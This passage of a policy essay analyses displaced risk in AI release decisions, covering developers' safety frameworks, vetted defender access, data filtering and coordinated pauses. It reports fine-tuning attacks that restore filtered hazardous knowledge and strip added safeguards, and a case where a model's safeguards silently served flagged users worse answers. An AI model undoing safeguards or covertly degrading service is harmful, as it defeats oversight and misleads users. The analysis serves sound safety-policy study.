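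A developer that wants to publish is more likely to assume that d is 1, because someone else will release the same thing. This ignores the users who give up and the time before a substitute appears. Even if every break-in continued, at the middle values of r weaker models would reduce the damage by the equivalent of 18 break-ins, before counting lost defense. Assuming that d is 1 can also make restraint look much worse than it is. If the destination is twice as dangerous, restraint doubles the harm when d is 1 but prevents 40 percent of it when d is 0.3.

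The share of users who move can differ from the share of harm that moves with them. In the earlier example of a hosted model with 1,000 users, 42 percent of all users switched to an open-weight model, but 80 percent of the criminals did. If r is 1.5, an assessor who uses 0.42 for d would conclude that the block prevented 37 percent of the harm, but using the criminals' figure of 0.8 shows that the block increased the harm by 20 percent.

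An assessor can also easily count the same rival twice. When the rival publishes after three months, d for the cyber model is 0.97 and restraint prevents six break-ins. That value of d already includes 18 break-ins that happen because the rival's model becomes available. An assessor who subtracts them again under R would conclude that restraint causes 12 extra break-ins. R should include only what the rival does differently because of the restraint, and only if d and r don't already cover it.

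## Deciding what displaced risk permits a developer to do

Suppose the developer of the cyber model learns that its rival would rush out a carelessly built model if the weights stayed private. There would then be 631 break-ins over the year, compared with 600 if the developer published the weights. By that count, keeping them private does more harm than good, but the developer may still hesitate to publish, because attackers would use its own weights in 200 of the 600 break-ins.

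A developer can try to settle whether restraint lowers total risk by estimating d and r. Those estimates don't settle whether it is permitted to do something dangerous because others will do it anyway. That depends on what the developer is responsible for, and people who agree on every number can still disagree about that.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He noticed that few people take it very seriously when they think about particular cases. Yet it is hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences. If the same harm will happen whoever does it, a person who refuses gives up a salary or a sale without helping anyone.

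Glover treated the excuse as one of several arguments that one person's act is too insignificant to matter. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, includes "size illusions" among the key points. A harm can look trivial just because it sits beside a much larger one. For example, publishing the cyber weights leads to 24 additional serious break-ins, which sounds minor when described as a 4 percent rise.

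In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a plate of a hundred baked beans, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch. The bandits later have moral doubts, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover responds with a principle of divisibility, under which each bandit has a share of the harm even when that share is too small for any victim to notice.

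A published model can spread harm in the same way. If 100,000 organizations are at risk, 24 extra break-ins raise the average organization's chance of suffering one by 0.024 percentage points. No hospital could detect that change in its own risk, but the developer would still have contributed to 24 break-ins.

The principle works for harm that builds up gradually. It helps less when all the harm happens once a threshold is reached and further contributions add nothing, as with the two developers in the earlier example who plan to publish on the same day. Neither release adds any break-ins if the other developer publishes anyway, but together the releases add 24 a year. The developers therefore have a good reason to seek an agreement, but one has much less reason to hold back alone if the other has definitely decided to publish.

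The Pomona notes also describe a worry that if people generally accepted such reasoning, they might excuse terrible behavior with bad arguments that it made no difference. One solution, which the notes trace to Glover's paper, is to keep the idea secret from all but a few people. Secrecy would be a poor safeguard for an AI developer, because the developer may have a commercial interest in the wrong answer and outsiders can correct a bad estimate of d only if they can see it.

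Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) raises the further objection that Glover assumes an act matters only if it makes a difference to other people. Someone who cares about fairness may think unfairness is bad even when it burdens no one. Suppose four developers have agreed to keep their hacking models private, and a fifth publishes one to win their customers. The fifth is taking advantage of the others' restraint, even if attackers already had something just as good. The objection is weaker when nobody else is holding back, because then there is no restraint to exploit.

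### If only outcomes count

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, would tell the developer to publish the weights if that does more good than harm overall. In the case where the rival rushes, this probably means publishing, since keeping the weights private leads to more break-ins. In the cases where the rival keeps to its plan, keeping the weights private prevents some harm, so publishing is justified only if its benefits outweigh that harm.

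Developers can easily overstate that benefit, because a rival that will soon supply the same dangerous capability will usually supply the same useful one too. In the middle case from the previous section, keeping the weights private prevents the equivalent of 22.6 average break-ins, or about $45 million in losses at $2 million each. Suppose legitimate users would gain $5 million a month from having the weights, apart from the defensive work already counted. The rival publishes after seven and a half months, so users lose $37.5 million by waiting, which is less than the losses prevented, and keeping the weights private is the better choice. Counting a full year of gains would put the benefit of publishing at $60 million and wrongly favor it.

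A developer is using two different comparison cases if it assumes that someone else will cause the harm but that only it can provide the benefit. If both the harm and the benefit would arrive anyway, the main gain from publishing is often the developer's own revenue or reputation. A consequentialist can count the revenue, but it is a weaker reason to publish than the one the developer may have started with.

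The excuse also works better for some hazards than for others. A criminal refused by one model can turn to another, so a rival's release may replace much of the misuse that a developer prevented by holding back its own model. But holding back an unreliable model prevents accidents caused by the developer's own agents without adding any at the rival, as long as the rival's agents would get out of control just as often either way. In that case, d is close to zero. A developer cannot excuse weak control over its own agents by pointing out that another company's are just as badly controlled.

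### Harm done and harm not prevented

Many people believe that we are more responsible for harm we cause than for harm we fail to prevent. A driver who runs someone over has done something worse than a passer-by who could have shouted a warning and didn't. On this view, the developer should treat break-ins that use its own model weights as more serious than other break-ins.

Suppose the developer counts each of those break-ins as w ordinary ones. Publishing then scores 400 + 200w, and keeping the weights private while the rival rushes scores 631. The two scores are equal when w is about 1.16. Someone who counts the developer's own contribution 20 percent more heavily would therefore keep the weights private, even though this leads to 31 more break-ins than publishing.

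The extra weight has limits, unless someone thinks contributing to harm is always forbidden. If the rival's model were dangerous enough to raise the total to 1,000 break-ins, w would have to exceed 3 to justify restraint. People who agree that doing harm is worse may disagree about whether it is more than three times worse.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example of what a simple comparison of outcomes can miss. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can get a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, the laboratory will hire someone who would pursue the research more zealously. In the terms used here, d is 1 and r is greater than 1, so a consequentialist would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as one more item to add up and ignores his special responsibility for what he himself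 does.

This objection applies more to an engineer asked to build the cyber model than to the company. An engineer can refuse as a matter of conscience. A company's directors also have to consider employees, investors and the public, and they may not share a conviction that the decision would violate. But a company can make promises, and breaking one may be wrong even when the outcome is no worse.

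Criminals choose to break into hospitals, which complicates the claim that the developer does harm by publishing its weights. Some people think that a free choice of this kind shifts most of the responsibility to whoever makes it, so a developer might deny responsibility for the 200 break-ins that use its weights.

But the rival also makes a free choice when it rushes and skips safety work. The developer cannot consistently ignore what criminals do with its weights while treating the rival's carelessness as a consequence of its own restraint. If other people's free choices remove the developer's responsibility, they do so in both cases, and the developer has no duty to publish to hold back the rival. If the developer is responsible for whatever it can foresee, it has to count both sets of break-ins.

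A more moderate view is that a free choice by someone else reduces responsibility without removing it, and that control matters too. The developer can decide who gets its model and how well to guard it, but can do much less about a rival's safety tests. This is a reason to give somewhat more weight to the break-ins its own model would make possible, but the developer can't work out from this whether w should be 1.1 or 3.

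### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Some developers have written rules for this situation into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case where another company releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

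The requirement to stay more protective than the rival can be easy to meet. If the rival has published its weights, users can remove any safeguards, so almost any filter on a hosted service would be more protective. The condition about overall risk is therefore the main constraint on the developer.

That condition covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two hundred extra break-ins at $2 million each would cost $400 million, which would not by itself count as severe harm. OpenAI could therefore relax a safeguard and still meet the condition even if ordinary break-ins rose.

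Relaxing a safeguard can also be the right decision. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, skilled criminals no longer need the developer's hosted model, but its filters may still block defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the break-in it suffered. Loosening the filters could help defenders while adding little to what skilled criminals can do. The developer would still have to consider casual offenders, who might use a convenient hosted service but never set up their own model.

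OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the public notice and other conditions to this ordinary review. A rival's release could therefore lead the group to judge OpenAI's existing safeguards sufficient without OpenAI announcing any adjustment.

OpenAI may change these rules. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as a result. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI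 had promised to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's earlier rules did not depend on what rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the original policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

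Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective February 24, ended that unconditional pledge. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from AI depends on many developers. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

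This is an argument about displaced risk. Anthropic expects that customers will move and that it will lose influence over how the industry develops. To test the argument, an assessor would need to estimate how much a pause would reduce that influence and how much harm the influence prevents. The policy gives no number for either.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME there was little sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

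The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also commits Anthropic to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
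- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then at least match their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can.

Developers are most likely to face a situation between these, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or hard to assess. Neither commitment then requires a delay. One careless competitor releases Anthropic from its commitment to match the others. Uncertainty has the same effect, because both commitments depend on clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

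Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it might pause in other circumstances too. In version 3.4, effective July 8, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no commitment requires it. This allows a pause like the one Anthropic announced in November, but it is a statement of intent, and readers cannot use it to predict when Anthropic would pause.

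If the risk from AI across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. An assessor could then see both figures recommended in the section on comparison cases.

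| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When rivals can affect the decision | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk |
| Minimum standard | Stronger safeguards than the rival's, and no meaningful rise in severe risk | A published case that the benefits justify the risks |
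| Public notice | Acknowledge the adjustment | Publish a Risk Report, with redactions if needed |
| Who decides | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve, as well as executives |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission. OpenAI sets a clearer limit on how far it can lower its safeguards, while Anthropic requires approval from more people and a fuller explanation.

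### Fixed baselines and legal duties

Developers can limit the influence of rivals by choosing a fixed baseline. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI, so a rival's new release cannot make a Google DeepMind model look less capable of harm. The company still has to decide what safeguards to require once a model crosses the threshold.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline has the same effect. The company uses a similar baseline when it chooses which risks to track, and it says Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly informed its criteria for that choice. One criterion is that a harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way without frontier AI. OpenAI therefore cannot stop tracking a risk just because another company's frontier model already creates it. It can still take that model into account later, when it decides how strong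 its safeguards should be.

Laws also limit these choices. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models the Act covers. The company says its Preparedness Framework reflects its own approach, which may go beyond legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard under the clause on rivals, it would be changing its own standard and would still have to meet its legal duties.

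The voluntary rules can still affect the law. GovAI notes that such frameworks have been a basis for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. If lawmakers copy what leading developers already do, a clause that lets those developers respond to careless rivals could eventually weaken the standard for everyone.

### How standards could fall together

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause on rivals drew criticism as soon as OpenAI introduced it. If every developer may lower its safeguards because another has, each can cite the others and standards can fall across the industry. OpenAI anticipated this problem and requires its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

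To test that requirement, suppose company A blocks 95 percent of malicious requests and company B blocks 90 percent. If both follow OpenAI's rule and measure each other correctly, A could cite B and drop to 91 percent. B, at 90 percent, could not then cite A to justify a drop, because it would have to block more than 91 percent to remain more protective than A. Neither company could cite the other to drop further, but a newcomer that blocks only 50 percent could lead both to drop to 51.

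This protection fails when companies underestimate each other's safeguards. Suppose each company's estimate is 10 points too low, and each stays one point above its estimate of the other. B blocks 90 percent, but A thinks it blocks 80 and drops to 81. B then thinks A blocks 71 percent and drops to 72, after which A drops to 63. Throughout, each company believes it is the more careful one. The condition about overall risk should stop this, but each step may look too small to increase the total meaningfully.

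OpenAI's promise to share information would help only if outsiders could measure the safeguards. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework generally does not state how much assurance its safeguards must provide, and therefore "isn't much of a commitment". If the requirement is vague, a developer can also lower its standard without anyone being able to prove it.

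Having many developers makes mistakes more likely to spread. Suppose five companies each consider publishing a similar model, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that someone else is about to do so. If their errors are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will publish because of this mistake. The others can then correctly say that the capability is already available, and use that to justify their own releases.

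### When the judge has a stake in the answer

A developer has a financial incentive to find a high d, because a low d may require it to give up revenue. This incentive can affect the result even if the developer doesn't lie. It can choose the earlier of two plausible dates for a rival's release, or count a weak substitute as good enough. In the cyber example, moving the rival's release from seven and a half months to three cuts the benefit of restraint from 22.6 break-ins to 6.4.

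Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, which made its incentives more visible. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at about $1.3 trillion and describes the pressure to satisfy investors while maintaining its safety values. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares rose after it announced a pause on November 30. This suggests that investors do not always punish restraint, but one day's share price is weak evidence, and Amodei, the chief executive, called the delays costly.

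Amodei also defends staying in the race. He opens *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by arguing that when many companies can build powerful AI, the way they build it "matters enormously". A careful developer can train its models better, hold back dangerous ones and show competitors that responsible practices are possible. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead to do this.

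The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to set an example encourages others to race. He also doubts the example is good enough, since he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He points out that a company can set an example from second place, so the argument for influence does not by itself justify trying to lead.

Both effects could be real. If Anthropic's example makes a rival's model 20 percent less dangerous but the race leads the rival to release it a year earlier, the net effect on risk depends on how much defenders could have done with that year. To apply the formula, the developer would have to count its effect on rivals when it goes ahead, not only when it holds back.

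*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 18, 2026) describes OpenAI holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and requiring stronger evidence about how its models behave, even though this slows releases. Competitors were launching their own models at the time, but OpenAI held Astra back because the model was unreliable, which a rival's launch would not have changed. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the hazard were misuse and criminals could get the same help elsewhere.

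### Public notice and outside review

Public notice lets other people challenge an estimate of displacement if it gives them enough information to check it. They can easily verify that a rival has released a dangerous model, but it is harder to verify that lowering a safeguard would not meaningfully increase risk, because that depends on the developer's private tests and usage data. In a useful notice, the developer would name the rival's model, give the assumed values of d and r, and say what evidence would lead it to restore the safeguard.

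Anthropic's policy goes further toward outside review, but review is not automatic when the company relies on marginal risk. The company must obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for outsiders to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The trust could therefore require an outside check on a displacement argument that the policy would otherwise leave to Anthropic's decision makers.

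The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success, and they can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of receiving a report, and does not yet require them to finish before the board and the trust review it. Criticism that arrives after a release can improve the next decision, but a developer cannot recall weights it has already published.

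Even an independent reviewer of one company may be unable to judge displacement, because it depends on other companies' plans. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is for outside bodies to oversee all leading developers. According to Scripps News, Amodei called on November 30 for mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organizations, including assessments of models that companies use only internally. Anthropic also plans to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

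If the same tests applied to every developer in a country, none could cite a domestic rival's failure to test as a reason to lower its own standard, though they could still cite developers abroad. A regulator that saw several companies' plans could at least check whether a rival release that a developer predicted was really coming, which the developer usually has to guess.

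## Choosing restraints that move less risk and checking the result

The developer of the cyber model has so far compared publishing its weights with keeping them on its own servers. It can also vary who gets the model, when they get it and what knowledge the model contains, or help the organizations that attackers would target.

A waterworks that makes its own chlorine avoids both the large tank and the extra deliveries. No option in AI works quite that well, but some move much less risk than others.

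| Option | What it mainly changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access for defenders | Cuts lost defensive work (L) | Checking users, and the risk that criminals get in |
| Publishing the weights later | Cuts L, compared with never publishing | Legitimate users wait, and the release is still permanent |
| Publishing weights trained without hazardous data | Cuts harm from the developer's own model while legitimate users keep access | Some useful knowledge goes too |
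| Pausing together with rivals | Lowers d and the harm from rivals' responses (R) | Agreement, monitoring and legal risk |
| Strengthening likely targets | Cuts the damage from attacks with any model, and may lower r | Money and skilled staff |

### Vetted access for defenders

With vetted access, a developer gives a less restricted model only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. This is meant to allow defensive work that a restriction would otherwise stop. It does little to deter criminals, who can still go elsewhere.

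Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI addresses this with a two-tier program called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general-purpose models for approved defenders. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, including building attacks to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using the program by September.

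The two tiers differ most on the hardest requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with its usual filters and 2.0 percent through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialized model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refused them.

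This is OpenAI's test of its own product, and completing a request doesn't mean the answer was good. The test also leaves out the everyday work Blue is meant for, such as analyzing malware. But some defenders find Blue too limited. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

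A small hospital may have nobody who could use either tier. OpenAI therefore also lets security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build the models into their products and services. These companies do not pass their access on to customers, as OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains. The hospital gets some of the benefit, and OpenAI does not have to vet it.

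Criminals can steal vetted accounts or obtain them by fraud. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires users to attest that their work is authorized. Since September 1 it has required individual accounts to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. Anthropic instead restricted Mythos Preview to a fixed group of companies, which is easier to guard but leaves out more defenders.

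Vetting would not solve the cyber developer's problem, because the lost defensive work comes from researchers who can't send confidential code to an outside server, however much the developer trusts them. The developer could install the model on locked-down computers in the researchers' offices, but each office would be another place from which to steal the weights. Suppose this recovered half of the lost work, preventing six of the 12 extra break-ins a year. If criminals got into the installed models twice a year and each intrusion led to three break-ins, those six new break-ins would cancel the gain.

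### Publishing the weights later

A developer can also keep a model private while it is among the most dangerous available, then publish it once other models have caught up. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary that opposes the practice, gives gpt-oss as an example. OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind the best closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later.

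Displaced risk, though, depends on how the developer's model compares with the best weights already public. In the cyber example, attackers carry out 50 break-ins a month once the rival has published an equally capable model, whether or not the developer publishes too. Waiting until the rival publishes therefore prevents as many break-ins as never publishing. After that, keeping the weights private only deprives legitimate users of a second good model.

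The developer still shouldn't treat the rival's release as automatic permission. A model can match another on average and still be better at the one task that makes a disaster possible, so the developer needs to run new tests on both. If several companies each wait for someone else to go first, the one with the lowest standards will determine when they all release. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. This would make the release date depend on safety instead of a competitor, but it could delay some models indefinitely.

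AI Frontiers argues that the delay is itself harmful. If open-weight models always trail, everyone who needs a capable model has to rent one from a few large companies, and can't inspect it, adapt it or keep their data from the developer. The scale of adaptation suggests the loss is real. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

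The commentary also argues that restrictions lacked evidence because the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". This claim was easier to defend in August 2025 than it is now, at least for hacking. In the 2026 tests on the Chrome browser, the strongest closed models were far ahead of the open-weight Kimi K3. A delay that preserves a gap like this protects people while the gap lasts, but the case for the delay weakens as the gap closes.

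### Leaving hazardous data out of open-weight models

Filtering the training data could let a developer publish a model's weights without the hazard. In the most thorough public test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, varying only what they removed from the data.

The researchers wanted to keep the models from learning facts related to biological weapons. First, a simple program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small AI classifier could read the rest and decide which were about dangerous biology. The whole process used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train a model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had caught, about 8 percent of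 the main training data.

The researchers tested what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology. A model could beat chance without knowing the subject, since always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent and chance was 25. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which a model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their general knowledge showed no measurable damage.

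Then the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, as someone who downloaded the weights might. They trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the kind of text they had removed, which took about 17 hours on two powerful chips. The models resisted the attack well through all 10,000 steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training within several hundred steps. One of the best of those safeguards, circuit breaking, failed quickly even when the further training used harmless Wikipedia text.

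The main weakness was that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness may not help an attacker much, since anyone who can find the right text can also read it.

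The results apply directly only to small models. The models tested had 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not try to make them competitive with the best of that size. A much larger model might work out some of what it was never taught. The questions also tested factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

Filtering can limit displaced risk because it gives most users no reason to switch models. A hospital that adapts the filtered model to summarize medical notes probably won't need the virology that was filtered out. Someone who wants the virology will look for an unfiltered model, so d for that person could still be close to 1, as it may have been with Stability AI's filtered image generator. Filtering helps most when a developer starts before any comparable unfiltered model is public, and when other developers filter too.

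Filtering would probably work less well for the cyber model. A language model can be useful without knowing how a virus becomes more transmissible, but finding a security flaw draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming. A filter strict enough to remove the model's ability to find flaws might also ruin its ability to program.

A filtered model can still use hazardous text supplied to it, and this weakness could be useful when a company hosts the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the hazardous knowledge, then connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. With this combination of filtering and vetted access, a criminal who got past the model's refusals would find little hazardous knowledge, but a vetted virologist could still do the work.

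### Pausing together

Restraint moves less activity elsewhere if the places it would most likely go are restrained too. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a way to do this. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. The developers would then study the capability, put safeguards in place and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

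The proposal comes in four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, share an auditor who tests everyone's models, or face a legal duty to test and pause. The weaker versions are quicker to set up but easier to abandon.

In the cyber example, if an agreement delayed the rival's release from the third month to the ninth, keeping the weights private would prevent 18 break-ins instead of 6. An agreement also solves the problem of two developers planning to publish on the same day.

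It would not affect weights that are already public, and it might not include the most important rival. Alaga and Schuett also saw antitrust law as a major obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. The consumers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 made much the same accusation. A shared auditor or a legal duty might reduce the antitrust risk because the companies would not have to agree on the terms among themselves.

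The letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 and Amodei's essay in September revived public debate about a slower pace, but neither can make a company stop when a rival's model fails a test. The promises to admit outside evaluators are more useful, because evaluators could reveal that a rival had broken a pause.

### Strengthening likely targets

The options so far all act on AI models. A developer can also help hospitals and water utilities repair their software before a capability spreads, which protects them whichever model an attacker uses.

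Better defenses can prevent far more harm than restraint. In the central forecast, the developer prevents only six break-ins over the year by keeping its weights private, and 594 still happen. Better defenses that stopped just 5 percent of those would prevent about 30.

If defenses cut the damage from every model equally, r stays the same even though total harm falls. Repairing known flaws might also lower r, because weaker open-weight models are much better at exploiting a known flaw than at finding a new one. Once the known flaw is fixed, their users have to find another.

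Operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defenses, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help them, aiming for the money to be used within six months. It covers subsidized access to Daybreak, training and technical support, with priority for organizations such as water systems, electric grid operators, local governments and small banks.

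The size of the commitment is hard to judge because OpenAI sets the price of the access it subsidizes. The number of flaws repaired at utilities would be a better measure than dollars. Some figures already exist for widely used software. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI spent $1.2 million on a search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and prepared patches for 948 potential issues, or about $1,270 each. OpenAI has also recruited more than 30 open-source projects, including the programming language Python, to a program that helps them turn reported flaws into fixes.

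Once a patch is ready, someone at the water utility still has to install it, perhaps on an old system that must keep running. The Stimson Center warns that the people who repair software often can't keep up with the flaws already reported, so a model that finds more of them could add to the backlog.

Better defenses can displace risk too. A gang that finds the large banks well protected may attack community banks instead. The crime research suggests that this displacement would usually cancel only part of the benefit, but it is a reason to start by defending the organizations least able to protect themselves.

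### Who decides who counts as a defender

Critics of vetted access argue that it gives a few companies and government agencies too much power, and that guarding the model uses money and attention that should go to general resilience. The Stimson Center makes both arguments about Mythos.

Its evidence on power is fairly strong. The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 normally notified users when they passed a request to a weaker model. But if the system flagged someone as possibly using the answers to train a competing model, it switched models without notice, so the user got worse answers and had no way of knowing. Anthropic apologized after researchers protested, and made these switches visible on June 11. The next day the White House imposed export controls, which also showed foreign customers that they could lose access overnight.

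Daybreak has a milder form of the problem. OpenAI promises to approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, at half the standard price, while an independent researcher has to apply and may not qualify. OpenAI may have good reasons for this, since a government agency is easier to verify, but the policy favors institutions that already have power.

The evidence on money is weaker. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, for 2027. That would hurt resilience, but nothing in its account shows that restrictions on AI models caused the proposed cut. Restrictions and resilience can also go together, since OpenAI's program for utilities uses restricted models to improve resilience. But the utilities may come to depend on OpenAI and have to pay full price when the subsidy ends.

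Restricting access temporarily answers much of the objection because it gives defenders time to make repairs. Even the Stimson Center accepts that this may have been right for Mythos. The developer should set an end date, publish its rules for granting access and let people it turns away appeal. It would still have power over those people, but they could challenge its decisions more easily.

### Writing the forecast down first

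The developer should record its estimates of d and r before it acts, whichever option it chooses. Otherwise it can too easily decide afterwards that it expected whatever happened. It could give a dated copy to an outside reviewer so that nobody can quietly revise the estimates.

Checking the forecast requires indicators in the places where the risk might move. Monthly tests of new open-weight models can show when a substitute appears. Download counts can show interest in it, though a single download could lead to many attacks or none. Incident reports can show how much damage attackers do, and investigators can sometimes tell which model the attackers used.

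Counting only the misuse that investigators trace to a particular model can undercount misuse of open-weight models, because the developer of a hosted model has logs and an open-weight model may leave none. Suppose investigators can identify the model in half of the attacks that use hosted models but only a tenth of those that use open-weight ones. If they trace 30 attacks to hosted models and 10 to open-weight ones, the true numbers are probably about 60 and 100, so anyone comparing the raw counts would wrongly conclude that more attacks use hosted models.

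The developer also can't tell from the total number of break-ins whether restraint worked. It expects to prevent between 6 and 24 out of 600, but a count that averages 600 a year would often come out 25 higher or lower by chance. The developer therefore has to check the steps that lead to the result.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists have a standard way to check for displacement after the fact. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ. It compares three areas before and after a crime prevention measure: the target area, a nearby buffer area where crime might move, and a control area that the measure shouldn't affect. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives the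 formula:

WDQ = (buffer after ÷ control after − buffer before ÷ control before) ÷ (target after ÷ control after − target before ÷ control before)

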